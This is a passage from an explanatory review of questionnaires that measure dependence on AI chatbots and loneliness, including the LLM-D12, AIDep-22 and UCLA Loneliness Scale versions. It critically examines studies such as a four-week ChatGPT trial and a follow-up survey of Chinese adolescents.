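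The participants came from an online recruitment platform in the UK in spring 2025. They had to use a chatbot almost daily or feel significantly dependent on one. After exclusions, 526 remained, with an average age of 28. The results describe committed users, so the average scores cannot serve as norms for the general population.

Yankouskaya and colleagues first checked whether people with higher overall dependency chose higher answers on each item. The seven items that failed were all reverse-worded, so agreeing with them indicated less dependency. The researchers point out that these items resemble symptoms of internet addiction, and take this as evidence that dependency on chatbots is something new. The reverse wording is a simpler explanation for the failures, since people often misread reversed statements.

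One item drafted for the LLM-D12 began as "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned", a typical item about loss of control. The team reworded it twice to make it less confrontational, and the final version, a statement that the person spent exactly the time they needed, failed the check. The LLM-D12 has little content on compulsive use partly because of this, so its separation from addiction scales is partly due to how the team phrased its questions.

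The team ran an exploratory factor analysis of the remaining 19 items on a random half of the sample. A standard test suggested three factors, but the team kept two because the third was weak. The two-factor solution fit poorly (RMSEA = 0.10), and the team removed seven more items that loaded weakly or overlapped too much with others. Only one of the six productivity items remained, while six of the seven items on social bonds did. Relying on a chatbot to get more work done may be a third kind of dependency that the finished scale barely covers.

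The remaining twelve items fit reasonably well in the other half of the sample, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.08. But according to the methods section, the team had first explored the full dataset, so this half was not a fully independent test. Alpha was 0.84 for the instrumental items and 0.91 for the relationship items. Two of the relationship items are nearly identical. Both begin "It helps me feel less alone", then one mentions needing to talk to someone and the other needing others less. They have the highest loadings on the scale, 0.94 and 0.93, and their repetition inflates the subscale's alpha.

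### How separate are the two halves?

The two factors correlate at about 0.71, so people who rely on a chatbot for decisions also tend to treat it as a companion. The instrumental factor narrowly passes the test that two CAIDS dimensions failed, because it explains an average of 0.504 of the variance in its own items and the squared correlation between the factors is 0.503. Another statistic, which compares correlations between the factors with correlations within them, was 0.59, well below the usual limit of 0.85. A one-factor model also fit much worse. The factors are distinct enough to score separately, though they are far from independent.

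Both halves correlated positively with trust in the chatbot, acceptance of AI and scores on a short internet-addiction test, but the links with trust and internet addiction were stronger for the instrumental half. The relationship items' weaker link with internet addiction supports treating companionship as separate from compulsion. The instrumental half also includes an item about losing track of time, which may contribute to the difference.

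Habits of use show the same pattern. After adjustment for frequency, device and place of use, people who used both voice and text scored 5.2 points higher on the relationship half than people who only typed, and 2.5 points higher on the instrumental half. Each half runs from 6 to 36, so the 5.2-point gap is substantial. However, only 67 people used both voice and text, and people who already want company may be more likely to choose voice.

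The relationship half still doesn't quite measure emotional dependence. None of its six items is about distress when the chatbot is unavailable. The two items about being without it, which mention lower confidence and unease over decisions, are in the instrumental half. Yankouskaya and colleagues write that relationship dependency is less about emotional attachment in the traditional sense than about seeing the chatbot as more than a tool. The craving items from the ADS-9 focus on need and distress but cover little of what the relationship is like. A researcher interested in the retired woman with the companion app would want both sets of items.

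### Two users with the same total

Omar and Ruth are two invented users who complete the LLM-D12. The table paraphrases the items and shows both users' answers beside the averages from the British sample. Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the table shows scores for the reverse-worded item after reversal.

| Item, paraphrased | British average | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
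| Less confident in decisions without it | 3.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Loses track of time while using it | 3.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 4.0 | 6 | 2 |
| Consults it on decisions that need only some effort | 3.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Goes to it first for help with decisions | 3.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Uneasy about deciding without it | 2.8 | 5 | 1 |
| **Instrumental total (6–36)** | **21.2** | **33** | **12** |
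| Shares private details with it | 2.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Treats it as a real companion | 2.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Less alone when wanting to talk | 2.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Finds that it adds to social life | 2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Uses it only as a tool (reversed) | 2.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Less alone, so less need for other people | 2.1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Relationship total (6–36)** | **14.3** | **9** | **30** |
| **Overall total (12–72)** | **35.5** | **42** | **42** |

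Both score 42, somewhat above the British average. Omar hands over decisions that he could make himself, and the most obvious risk is that he stops trusting his own judgement. Ruth makes her own decisions but confides in the chatbot and feels less need for other people. Advice to practise deciding alone would not help Ruth, and advice to see more friends might not help Omar. Someone who answered 3 to half the items and 4 to the other half would also score 42, without leaning strongly either way. Tran and colleagues similarly criticise scales with a single severity score because people seeking efficiency and people coping with loneliness can get similar scores.

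The subscales also lose some information. Ruth's rating of 4 for losing track of time counts toward the instrumental subscale, although she loses track while chatting about her day. Neither subscale shows whether she had friends before she began using the AI, or whether Omar's decisions have become worse.

### Does dependency mean that something is wrong?

Yankouskaya and colleagues think that emotional attachment to conversational AI need not involve compulsive use. They cite research suggesting that some people have stable, intentional relationships with systems such as Alexa and Replika without losing control or coming to harm. They also warn against treating two hours with a chatbot like two hours of gaming, because chatbot use typically consists of short, purposeful exchanges.

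Their view is reasonable, but their study could not test it. The team did not measure sleep, friendships or work performance, so nobody knows how well the high scorers were functioning. The team dropped a candidate item labelled as being about less time for life because it loaded weakly. The item closest to harm is about needing other people less, but some people, such as those with exhausting relatives, could find that a relief.

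The authors say it remains unclear when supportive companionship becomes dependency. They consider the point at which a chatbot begins to replace human relationships, rather than add to them, particularly important. Finding that point requires data on how a person's relationships change over time, but they surveyed participants only once.

### The Spanish and Arabic versions

The Spanish translation also supports the split between instrumental and relationship dependency, although it fits less well than the original. Every item in the Spanish version, including the one reversed item kept from the British version, passed the check that had eliminated seven of the British candidates.

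Tran and colleagues report that an Arabic version also had two factors, with good discriminant validity and alphas above 0.85. They describe the English original the same way, but the alpha for its instrumental factor was 0.84. Finding two factors in each language is encouraging, but comparing scores between countries would still require measurement invariance.

### Newer scales

In a psychology convention poster, *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) presented a five-item scale meant to measure emotional dependence separately from task use and time spent. They tested it on 5,855 participants, many more than other emotional dependence scales have had. They report strong reliability, a single factor, and items that work the same way across sexes and school stages. Their abstract gives neither the items nor any coefficients, so it does not show how well the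 scale separates emotional dependence from task use.

The AIDep-22 measures emotional dependence and loss of control in one questionnaire. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) began with 26 items and dropped four after a review by five experts. The remaining 22 cover emotional dependence, functional dependence (needing AI to complete tasks), cognitive dependence (letting it do the thinking) and loss of control. The team gave the questionnaire to two samples of 400 students at one university, using one sample to explore its structure and the other to confirm it.

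The four factors fit the second sample almost perfectly (CFI = 0.99, RMSEA = 0.02), and the correlations between them were only 0.21 to 0.26, so any two share at most 7 per cent of their variance. These correlations are suspiciously low, though if accurate they are the clearest evidence that emotional dependence and compulsive use are different things. "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" counts as emotional, while "I feel inadequate in my studies without the support of AI" counts as functional, and one would expect students who agree with either statement to agree with the other far more often than these correlations imply. About one student in nine never or rarely used AI, so some were also answering questions about a dependence they could hardly have developed.

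Most of the emotional items also concern calm or anxiety over studying, a narrower feeling than their name suggests, so a student could score high without any affection for the chatbot. The other results fit this academic focus. Total scores were lower among students with more confidence in their academic ability (a correlation of −0.46), and they were much more closely related to the variety of uses (0.48) than to time spent (0.12). If the four factors are almost unrelated, the total has the same problem as Omar's and Ruth's. Wu and colleagues nevertheless classify average scores of 3.5 or more, on a scale from 1 to 5, as high dependence.

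Other researchers use attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain how children seek safety and comfort from caregivers and later applied to adult relationships. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University published the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale in 2025. It measures attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. Attachment anxiety includes wanting emotional reassurance from AI and worrying that its responses will be inadequate. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with being close to AI.

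Scores on these two attachment dimensions describe how someone relates to a chatbot, not how much they use it or whether they can stop. A person who scores low on both may be comfortable confiding in a chatbot and untroubled when it responds badly. The same person could score high on the relationship half of the LLM-D12 and low on the craving items of the ADS-9. Someone who has never thought of a chatbot as something to be close to would probably also score low on both dimensions, so researchers need to know whether a relationship exists before they interpret its style.

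## What can the UCLA Loneliness Scale show about chatbot use?

Psychologists wrote the UCLA Loneliness Scale in the 1970s to study how people feel about their relationships with other people, and researchers now also give it to chatbot users. Its scores can show whether users are lonelier than non-users and whether their loneliness changes over time. The scores don't measure dependence on a chatbot, and a single survey can't establish whether chatbots make people lonelier.

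### Versions and short forms

Russell, Peplau and Ferguson published the first version of the scale in *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978). It had 20 items and an alpha of 0.96, and scores taken two months apart correlated at 0.73. Every item described dissatisfaction, so a person inclined to agree with everything would score as lonely. For *The Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale* (1980), Russell, Peplau and Cutrona therefore wrote 19 items about satisfaction with relationships and gave them to 162 students along with the original 20. They kept the ten positive and ten negative items that best matched the students' answers to direct questions, such as how lonely they had felt in the past two weeks.

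In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, Russell (1996) tested the scale with data from students, nurses, teachers and older people. Its items are questions about how often a person feels a certain way, and scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.73. A model with one factor for loneliness and one each for positive and negative wording fitted the answers very well, which suggests that a person's score depends partly on how they respond to the wording.

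Twenty items are too many for some surveys. The ULS-8, which Hays and DiMatteo published in 1987, uses eight items from the 1980 version. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) kept only three items for telephone interviews: lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. It also reduced the answer options from four to three, because people on the telephone forgot the longer list. Small studies use this form too. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) gave it to 18 users of companion apps.

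In *Reclassifying the UCLA 'Loneliness' Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues used answers from 21,589 people to calculate how well each short form reproduces the total score on the full 1980 scale. The short forms share items with the full scale, which inflates the match, so the table also gives their figures adjusted for this overlap.

| Form | Items | Cronbach's alpha | Variance shared with the 1980 total | Adjusted for shared items |
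|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1978) | 20 | 0.96 | 83% | – |
| Revised (1980) | 20 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Version 3 (1996) | 20 | 0.89–0.94 | – | – |
| ULS-8 (1987) | 8 | – | 88% | 78% |
| Three-item scale (2004) | 3 | 0.72 | 71% | 59% |

### Feeling lonely and having people to turn to

Russell and colleagues tested the 1980 version on a second sample of 237 students. Lonelier students spent more time alone (a correlation of 0.41) and had fewer close friends (−0.44). Loneliness also correlated with depression (0.51) and low self-esteem (0.49), but it was not the same as either. Measures of mood and personality together accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and direct questions about being lonely accounted for a further 18 per cent. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the team had chosen the scale's items for their agreement with those direct questions.

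Maher and colleagues argue that the scale combines a feeling of loneliness with a judgement about one's social network. They recruited 352 people in pairs, mostly couples and friends, who rated both themselves and each other. They used these ratings to estimate correlations after removing individual bias and error. The three-item scale correlated at 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely". A different set of three items, which the team had chosen to represent the full scale, correlated at 0.82 with that statement and at −0.84 with social support. The corrected figures are imprecise because the members of each pair agreed only modestly about each other. Still, the three-item scale seems to measure mostly the feeling, while the full scale measures both.

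The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, had long called the shorter measure the "UCLA 3-item" scale, but corrected the name in August 2025 in a notice on its *Measuring loneliness* (2018). The difference between the three-item and 20-item scales matters for chatbot research because a companion app might make someone feel less lonely without bringing anyone new into their life. In that case, the three-item score should fall further than the 20-item score, and two teams studying the same users with different scales could reach different conclusions.

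### Does a chatbot count as a companion?

Marek, an invented user, lives alone and talks to a companion app every night. The table shows two sets of scores for his ULS-8 answers, one if he thinks only of people when answering and one if he also thinks of the chatbot. Answers run from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two items describe the absence of loneliness, so the researcher reverses their scores by subtracting each answer from 5.

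| Item | Counting only people | Counting the chatbot too |
|---|---|---|
| I lack companionship | 4 | 2 |
| There is no one I can turn to | 3 | 1 |
| I am an outgoing person (reversed) | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| I feel left out | 3 | 3 |
| I feel isolated from others | 3 | 3 |
| I can find companionship when I want it (reversed) | 1 → 4 | 4 → 1 |
| I am unhappy being so withdrawn | 2 | 2 |
| People are around me but not with me | 3 | 3 |
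| **Total (8–32)** | **25** | **18** |
| **Average (1–4)** | **3.13** | **2.25** |

Marek's life is the same in both columns, but his two averages differ by 0.88. That is more than the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another) at the start of the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which was 0.77.

Some items on the UCLA Loneliness Scale leave unclear whether a chatbot counts. About half of the 20 items in the 1980 version refer explicitly to people or friends, as in "There are people I can talk to", and few users would count a chatbot when answering these. The companionship items are less specific, and because a chatbot is available at any hour, users who count it could truthfully answer that they can often find companionship when they want it. This ambiguity affects the short forms more, because companionship items make up two of the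 eight items in the ULS-8 and one of the three in the three-item scale, but only two of the 20 in the full scale.

If Marek feels accompanied by the chatbot, he can reasonably count it, and his lower score correctly reflects his relief. But someone who feels no better would get the same lower score by interpreting "companionship" broadly. Maher and colleagues studied the scale among the general public rather than chatbot users, so their results don't show how chatbot users interpret it. Researchers could find out by asking users to think aloud as they answer, or by telling a random half of them to count only people and comparing the two groups' scores. In the meantime, they could report the companionship items separately from the item about isolation from others.

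### Why a loneliness score is not a dependence score

A woman who can't get through an evening without her companion app may report little loneliness because the app relieves it. Similarly, a patient's pain can fall while his dependence on painkillers grows, and a doctor who recorded only the pain would miss the dependence.

At the end of the four-week trial, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A researcher who used the loneliness score as a substitute for the dependence score, or the reverse, would have got the direction of that difference wrong.

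### Three explanations for a correlation

Dagnino and colleagues found that loneliness tends to be correlated with both compulsive use and emotional dependence, mostly in studies that surveyed people only once. The correlation has at least three possible explanations.

Lonely people may seek out chatbots. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found signs of this in real conversations with a companion app and in app reviews, where some users mention unprompted that they are lonely. They also cite a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student.

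Chatbots may make people lonelier. Someone who spends his evenings with a chatbot may turn down invitations until his friends stop sending them. He may not notice for months because he has the chatbot for company.

A third factor, such as depression, social anxiety or a bereavement, may cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about being rejected or abandoned, is a plausible candidate. *Psychometric analysis of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8)* found that Taiwanese students who were more anxiously attached were also lonelier, and Dagnino and colleagues link anxious attachment to emotional dependence on AI. Adjusting for such traits can change a correlation considerably. When Russell and colleagues adjusted for mood and personality, the correlation between loneliness and number of close friends shrank from −0.44 to −0.27. But researchers can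 adjust only for what they have measured, so they can't rule out depression if their survey omits it.

These explanations can all be true at once, and a survey can even make a helpful app look harmful. Suppose that new users of a companion app average 45 on the 20-item scale and the app lowers their average to 40, while non-users stay at 36. A survey taken at that point would show users scoring 4 points lonelier than non-users, and a careless reader would conclude that the app had made them lonelier.

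### Experiments with companion chatbots

Experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers randomly assign who talks to a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues compared a single session with an AI companion to talking to a person, watching YouTube videos and doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos did. Participants had underestimated how much it would help. In another condition, the researchers told participants the chatbot was a human, to separate the effect of the conversation from that of believing someone was there.

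The team then followed people for seven days, again with a control condition, and the companion consistently reduced loneliness. Another experiment compared a companion of the team's own design with an assistant that expressed no empathy and a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This finding is useful to designers, but feeling heard could also make people come back more often than they would like.

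People who rate their loneliness before and after a conversation may guess what the researchers hope to find. In a final study, De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness only after the conversation and still found a benefit. This reduces the concern, but participants could still have guessed the purpose from the questions at the end.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which chatbots compared less favourably with humans. Loneliness fell less among people who texted an AI companion every day than among those paired at random with another person. The comparison may not have been fair, because the human pairs had first met briefly in person and it's unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But the two results are compatible, since a good chatbot can imitate most of what a stranger offers in one short chat,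 while a peer who writes every day may become a friend.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and gave them the 20-item UCLA scale four times. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of final scores would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly 4 points. Repeated measurement makes a study more sensitive, so a large benefit or harm over three weeks seems unlikely, at least for people assigned to use a chatbot.

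Some participants may have reacted differently from others. People who wanted more company attributed more human qualities to Replika, and people who attributed more human qualities to it reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Participants judged this impact themselves, and the measure didn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the desire for company, so these findings have the same three possible explanations as those of any survey.

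### What minutes and days can't show about months

The UCLA items concern how often people feel lonely in general. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't change how often someone has felt left out, so researchers who measure relief within a session are measuring how lonely people feel at that moment, which other things, such as a glass of wine, might also reduce.

Longer studies need comparison groups because scores change on their own. In the 1980 student sample, the standard deviation was about 10.5 points. If scores two months apart correlate at 0.73, as they did for the original version, the standard deviation of individual changes is 10.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.73)), or about 7.7 points. Roughly a third of people's scores would therefore rise or fall by more than that, even if the average stayed the same. People may also be most likely to install a companion app when they are loneliest, and many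 would have felt better a month later without it.

The most worrying effects of chatbot use could take the longest to appear. Friendships weaken slowly, and interest in a new app fades over months. A seven-day study may therefore record the early relief from loneliness but miss the later loss of friendships.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. This result is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but the researchers measured interaction with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't observe whether it had fallen.

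Almost two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, and those who return may differ in loneliness from those who don't. Russell and colleagues saw this problem in their first sample, where men scored about 5 points lonelier than women. The men who came back for retesting were lonelier than the men who didn't, which could explain the whole difference between men and women. That difference did not appear in their second sample.

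### Why cut-offs don't transfer

Between Sessions' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (version 3)* (2022), a worksheet for therapists, classifies totals below 28 as little or no loneliness, 28 to 43 as moderate and above 43 as high. Among the students Russell and colleagues tested in 1980, the median was 35 for men and 34 for women, so well over half would have counted as at least moderately lonely. Students who weren't dating anyone averaged 43.1, at the border of the high band. The moderate band probably includes a lot of ordinary experience, although most of these students may have been lonely.

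Scoring also depends on the version of the scale. Version 3 has nine reversed items where the 1980 version has ten, because "I do not feel alone" became a question about how often a person feels alone. Using the newer scoring key with the older items can make a total wrong by up to 3 points. Guingrich and Graziano scored answers from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, so their totals run from 0 to 60. A participant who scored 30 in their study would score 50 on the usual range, but would look only moderately lonely to anyone who applied the worksheet's bands without converting the score.

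Answer options have a similar effect on the three-item scale. Hughes and colleagues found an average of 3.89 in a national telephone survey with three options and 6.1 in a Chicago study with four. The possible totals are 3 to 9 and 3 to 12, so the averages lie 15 per cent and 34 per cent of the way up their ranges. The gap remains after rescaling, and some of it may come from differences between the two groups. A cut-off of 6 would pick out unusually lonely people in the national survey, but the Chicago average is above it.

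Clinicians have no standard diagnosis of loneliness against which to check a cut-off. A researcher could choose one for a specific purpose, such as the score above which people's health tends to decline, but would need to test it again in each population. Choosing a cut-off for chatbot users is harder still if some of them count the chatbot as a companion. With a cut-off of 20 on the ULS-8, Marek would be classed as lonely under one reading of "companionship" but not the other.

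## What have trials and follow-up studies found with these scales?

In the largest trial to use these scales, people who talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day did not, on average, become more dependent on it between the first and fourth weeks. Those who talked longer had worse scores, but they chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have been the cause. In the largest follow-up study, of Chinese adolescents, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety.

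### How the four-week trial worked

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, enrolled 2,539 US adults and gave each a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Participants agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 if they finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups. The two voices differed only in the model's hidden instructions. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal, composed and efficient, and the engaging voice to be spirited and to reflect the user's emotions. A third of the participants talked about whatever they liked, a third received a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for), and a third received a daily impersonal one (such as ideas for budgeting).

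The team measured loneliness with the ULS-8, emotional dependence with the five craving items from the ADS-9, and problematic use with the PCUS. They measured socialising with six questions about how many relatives and friends a person sees, confides in and could ask for help. They first measured loneliness and socialising before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, because questions about those two make little sense to someone who hasn't yet used the chatbot. The trial would therefore miss any dependence that formed in the first few days and then stayed level.

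Of the people enrolled, 981 (39 per cent) completed the study. The team excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, sent very few messages, returned surveys late or used the wrong mode. The smallest of the nine groups had 99 people and the average group had 109, so losses were fairly even. But the results probably leave out people who got bored with the chatbot or whose lives became too chaotic for daily surveys.

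### What the coefficients mean

The table shows the starting averages and the main regression results. Each coefficient is a difference in the final score between people with the same starting score, time spent with the chatbot, age and gender.

| | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting average (standard deviation) | 2.22 (0.77) | 3.23 (0.92) | 1.45 (0.73) | 1.20 (0.35) |
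| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.040 | 0.012 | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.034 | 0.030 | **−0.114** | **−0.041** |
| Impersonal topics, compared with free choice | 0.022 | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | 0.032 | −0.012 | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| Each extra standard deviation of daily time | **0.034** | **−0.054** | **0.106** | **0.040** |

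The coefficients are in points on each scale. Fang and colleagues call them β, which often denotes standardised values, but they standardised only age and daily time. The size of the unexplained variation in emotional dependence confirms this, because it implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points in the final scores. That is close to the 0.73 at the start, whereas a standardised outcome would have a standard deviation of 1.

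The differences between chatbots are therefore small. The largest is between the engaging voice and text. Dependence was 0.114 points lower with the engaging voice, or about 0.16 standard deviations. That is a little over half a point on the five-item total, which runs from 5 to 25.

Most of these differences are also less certain than the paper suggests. The main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, the number expected from 4,905 rows of data, or five per participant. The analysis seems to have counted each participant's final score five times, once for each survey. This doesn't change the coefficients, but it makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.2. Bold type in the table marks the coefficients that remain significant at the 5 per cent level after correcting for this. The engaging voice is still associated with less dependence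 and less problematic use, though the result for problematic use is only just significant. Personal topics are associated with slightly more loneliness and slightly less dependence, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Two other analyses in the paper support this more cautious reading. The first adds more than thirty traits and opinions as predictors, and its standard errors are about twice as large, as expected with 981 people. In this analysis, the engaging voice keeps its advantage for dependence and problematic use, but not for loneliness. The second uses the scores from every week and shows no significant effect of mode or topic on any outcome. It includes the first measurements, which would dilute any difference that emerged late, so it doesn't rule out a small effect in the final week.

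According to the paper's abstract, the advantages of voice also faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. This claim relies on interaction tests, which check whether the link between time and outcome differs between groups. With the neutral voice, time had a steeper link to problematic use (by 0.028 points per standard deviation of time) and to reduced socialising (by 0.055). Neither difference is significant with the corrected standard errors, and nor is the steeper rise in dependence among people who spent longer on impersonal topics.

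### Nobody randomised the time

Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot, just over the required five. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to about 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion account of the trial, splits participants into ten equal groups by total time. The groups that spent the most time with the chatbot had significant increases in dependence and problematic use, and significant decreases in socialising.

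These are the strongest statistical links in the trial, and they remain significant after the correction. Among people with the same score after week one, those whose daily time was one standard deviation above average finished about 0.2 points more dependent than those one standard deviation below. But the direction of causation is unclear, since people who are becoming dependent on the chatbot will talk to it more. The two PCUS items about time also account for part of the link with problematic use.

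Vasiliu concludes from the trial that frequency of use matters more than the type of conversation. However, the type of conversation was randomised, while participants chose how long to talk. The coefficient for time can be large because people who choose to talk longer differ from those who don't, even if talking longer has no effect.

Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison between modes, because the mode itself affected how long people talked. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day and people with text for 4.35. A company deciding whether to offer an engaging voice would want to know its whole effect, including any that comes from longer conversations. The paper's intervals for the differences in time imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 minutes. The engaging-voice group's extra 1.8 minutes would then be associated with about 0.07 points more dependence,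 which cancels most of its 0.114-point advantage. Without the adjustment, the gap between the groups would be about 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

This rough calculation weakens the claim that an engaging voice protects people, since the advantage mostly disappears when they are free to talk for longer. It also does not support the fear that such a voice makes people dependent, because people given that voice talked more but ended up no more dependent than those who typed. A better test would randomly assign people to five minutes or an hour a day, though few ethics boards would approve much more than an hour.

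### Most people scored near the minimum

An average of 1.20 on the PCUS is a total of about 13, and the lowest possible total is 11. Someone could get 13 by choosing the lowest answer to nine items and the second-lowest to the other two. The standard deviation of 0.35 is larger than the 0.20 gap between the average and the minimum of 1, so the scores must be lopsided, with most people at or close to 1 and a few much higher.

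Statisticians call this a floor effect. A person who already scores 1 can't score lower, so the benefit of a chatbot design that reduces dependence can be measured only among the minority who have some. The averages also don't show how many people changed or by how much. A difference of 0.114 points in emotional dependence could arise if 57 people in every 100 moved by one step on one item, which hardly matters, or if about six in every 100 moved by two whole points, which would matter a lot.

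The trial could detect increases more easily than decreases, because nearly everyone's scores had room to rise. Average dependence changed by −0.01 points a week and problematic use by 0.00, neither significantly. This is fairly good evidence that a few minutes a day with ChatGPT doesn't make the typical adult more dependent over three weeks. The trial provides little evidence about heavy users. More than half of the Chinese students in one of Chen and colleagues' CAIDS samples used conversational AI for over two hours a day, several times as long as the heaviest user in the trial.

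Loneliness and socialising both fell by about 0.02 points a week, or 0.08 over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether these changes would have happened without one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

### People who started with high scores

People who scored high at first tended to score lower at the end, and people who scored low tended to rise slightly. This usually happens when researchers repeat an imprecise measurement, because some of the high scores come from an unusually bad week. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the changes.

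The pattern differed by conversation type. For a woman of average age in the text group, with average daily time and a problematic-use score of 2 after the first week, the regression predicts a final score of 1.76 if she chose her own topics, 1.67 if she had personal topics and 1.99 if she had impersonal ones. The difference between impersonal topics and free choice remains significant after the correction. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to depend on the chatbot for advice and decisions rather than for comfort. That may be right, but few participants scored as high as 2, and the topics could already have affected the first measurement, which came after a week of the assigned conversations.

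The team also looked for traits that went with worse outcomes. People who had used companion apps such as Character.AI more often before the trial were more emotionally dependent at the end, by 0.12 points for each step on a five-step frequency scale. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent, but they rated their trust at the end, so either the trust or the dependence could have come first. The paper also says that older people became more dependent, but the coefficient in its table is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, which is no evidence of a difference.

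### Dependence and distress among Chinese adolescents

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is an observational follow-up study of adolescents with an average age of 13. The researchers surveyed 5,057 of them in the spring of 2022 and 3,843 of the same group in the autumn, using paper questionnaires that teachers handed out in class. The sample is the largest in Dagnino and colleagues' review.

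The team measured dependence on AI with five items adapted from smartphone addiction scales, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They classified pupils as dependent if their average score was above 2.

| | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Felt dependent on AI | 9.56% | 17.27% |
| Used it excessively | 12.32% | 19.74% |
| Harm to studies and relationships | 9.35% | 14.08% |
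| Withdrawal symptoms | 9.68% | 15.51% |
| Loss of control | 15.73% | 19.91% |
| **Classified as dependent** | **17.14%** | **24.19%** |

In both seasons, more pupils were classified as dependent than reported even the most common symptom. This can happen because the threshold is low. A pupil who chooses 2 (still on the disagreeing side) for four statements and 3 for the fifth averages 2.2 and counts as dependent. So the figures of 17 and 24 per cent are better read as the share of pupils who didn't firmly reject the statements than as a rate of addiction.

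The rise in dependence is easier to believe than the level, since all five items increased and the average went from 1.52 to 1.70. But Cronbach's alpha also rose on the dependence, depression and anxiety questionnaires (from 0.88 to 0.95 for dependence), which means pupils answered more uniformly the second time. Some may have ticked the same column all the way down.

It's also unclear which kind of AI the pupils depended on. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include social robots and voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaomi's Xiaoai. The definition printed in the paper also names ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but neither was available in the spring of 2022. Either the team updated the wording for publication or the reported dates are wrong. If the dates are right, most pupils must have been thinking of voice assistants. Vasiliu nevertheless presents the two percentages as data on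 generative AI chatbots. They are a poor guide to how many teenagers depend on today's chatbots.

### Which came first?

Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model to study which came first, depression or dependence. In effect, they took pupils who were equally dependent in the spring and checked whether the more depressed ones were more dependent by the autumn. They also checked whether, among equally depressed pupils, the more dependent ones were more depressed later. They adjusted for age, gender and family status.

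Depression and anxiety in the spring predicted dependence in the autumn, with standardised coefficients of 0.104 and 0.078. Both are medium-sized by the study's benchmarks for this kind of model. Dependence did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety, with a coefficient of 0.018 for each. Because the study had 3,843 pupils, the interval around 0.018 is narrow, from about −0.01 to 0.045, so any effect of dependence on later distress was probably small over that period.

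The reasons pupils gave for using AI fit this order. More depressed pupils became more likely to use it to escape their problems or to avoid being alone, and pupils with those motives became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or to look things up did not predict later dependence. However, the path from depression to dependence through escape had a coefficient of 0.008, less than a tenth of the link between depression and later dependence, so most of that link remains unexplained.

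The team concludes that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present. Their data support this for 2022, when dependence was weak and the technology was much less capable. They also suggest that AI could help relieve adolescents' emotional problems, but the study offers no real evidence for this, since dependence predicted neither more distress nor less. Two surveys a few months apart can miss harm that takes years to develop and, as the team notes, harm that comes and goes within days.

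A two-wave model also mixes stable differences between people with changes within one person. For example, a girl who has been unhappy for years and has relied on AI since she first had it contributes to the result, even if she never uses it more when she feels worse. Separating the two usually takes at least three waves.

### Studies with a comparison group or a longer follow-up

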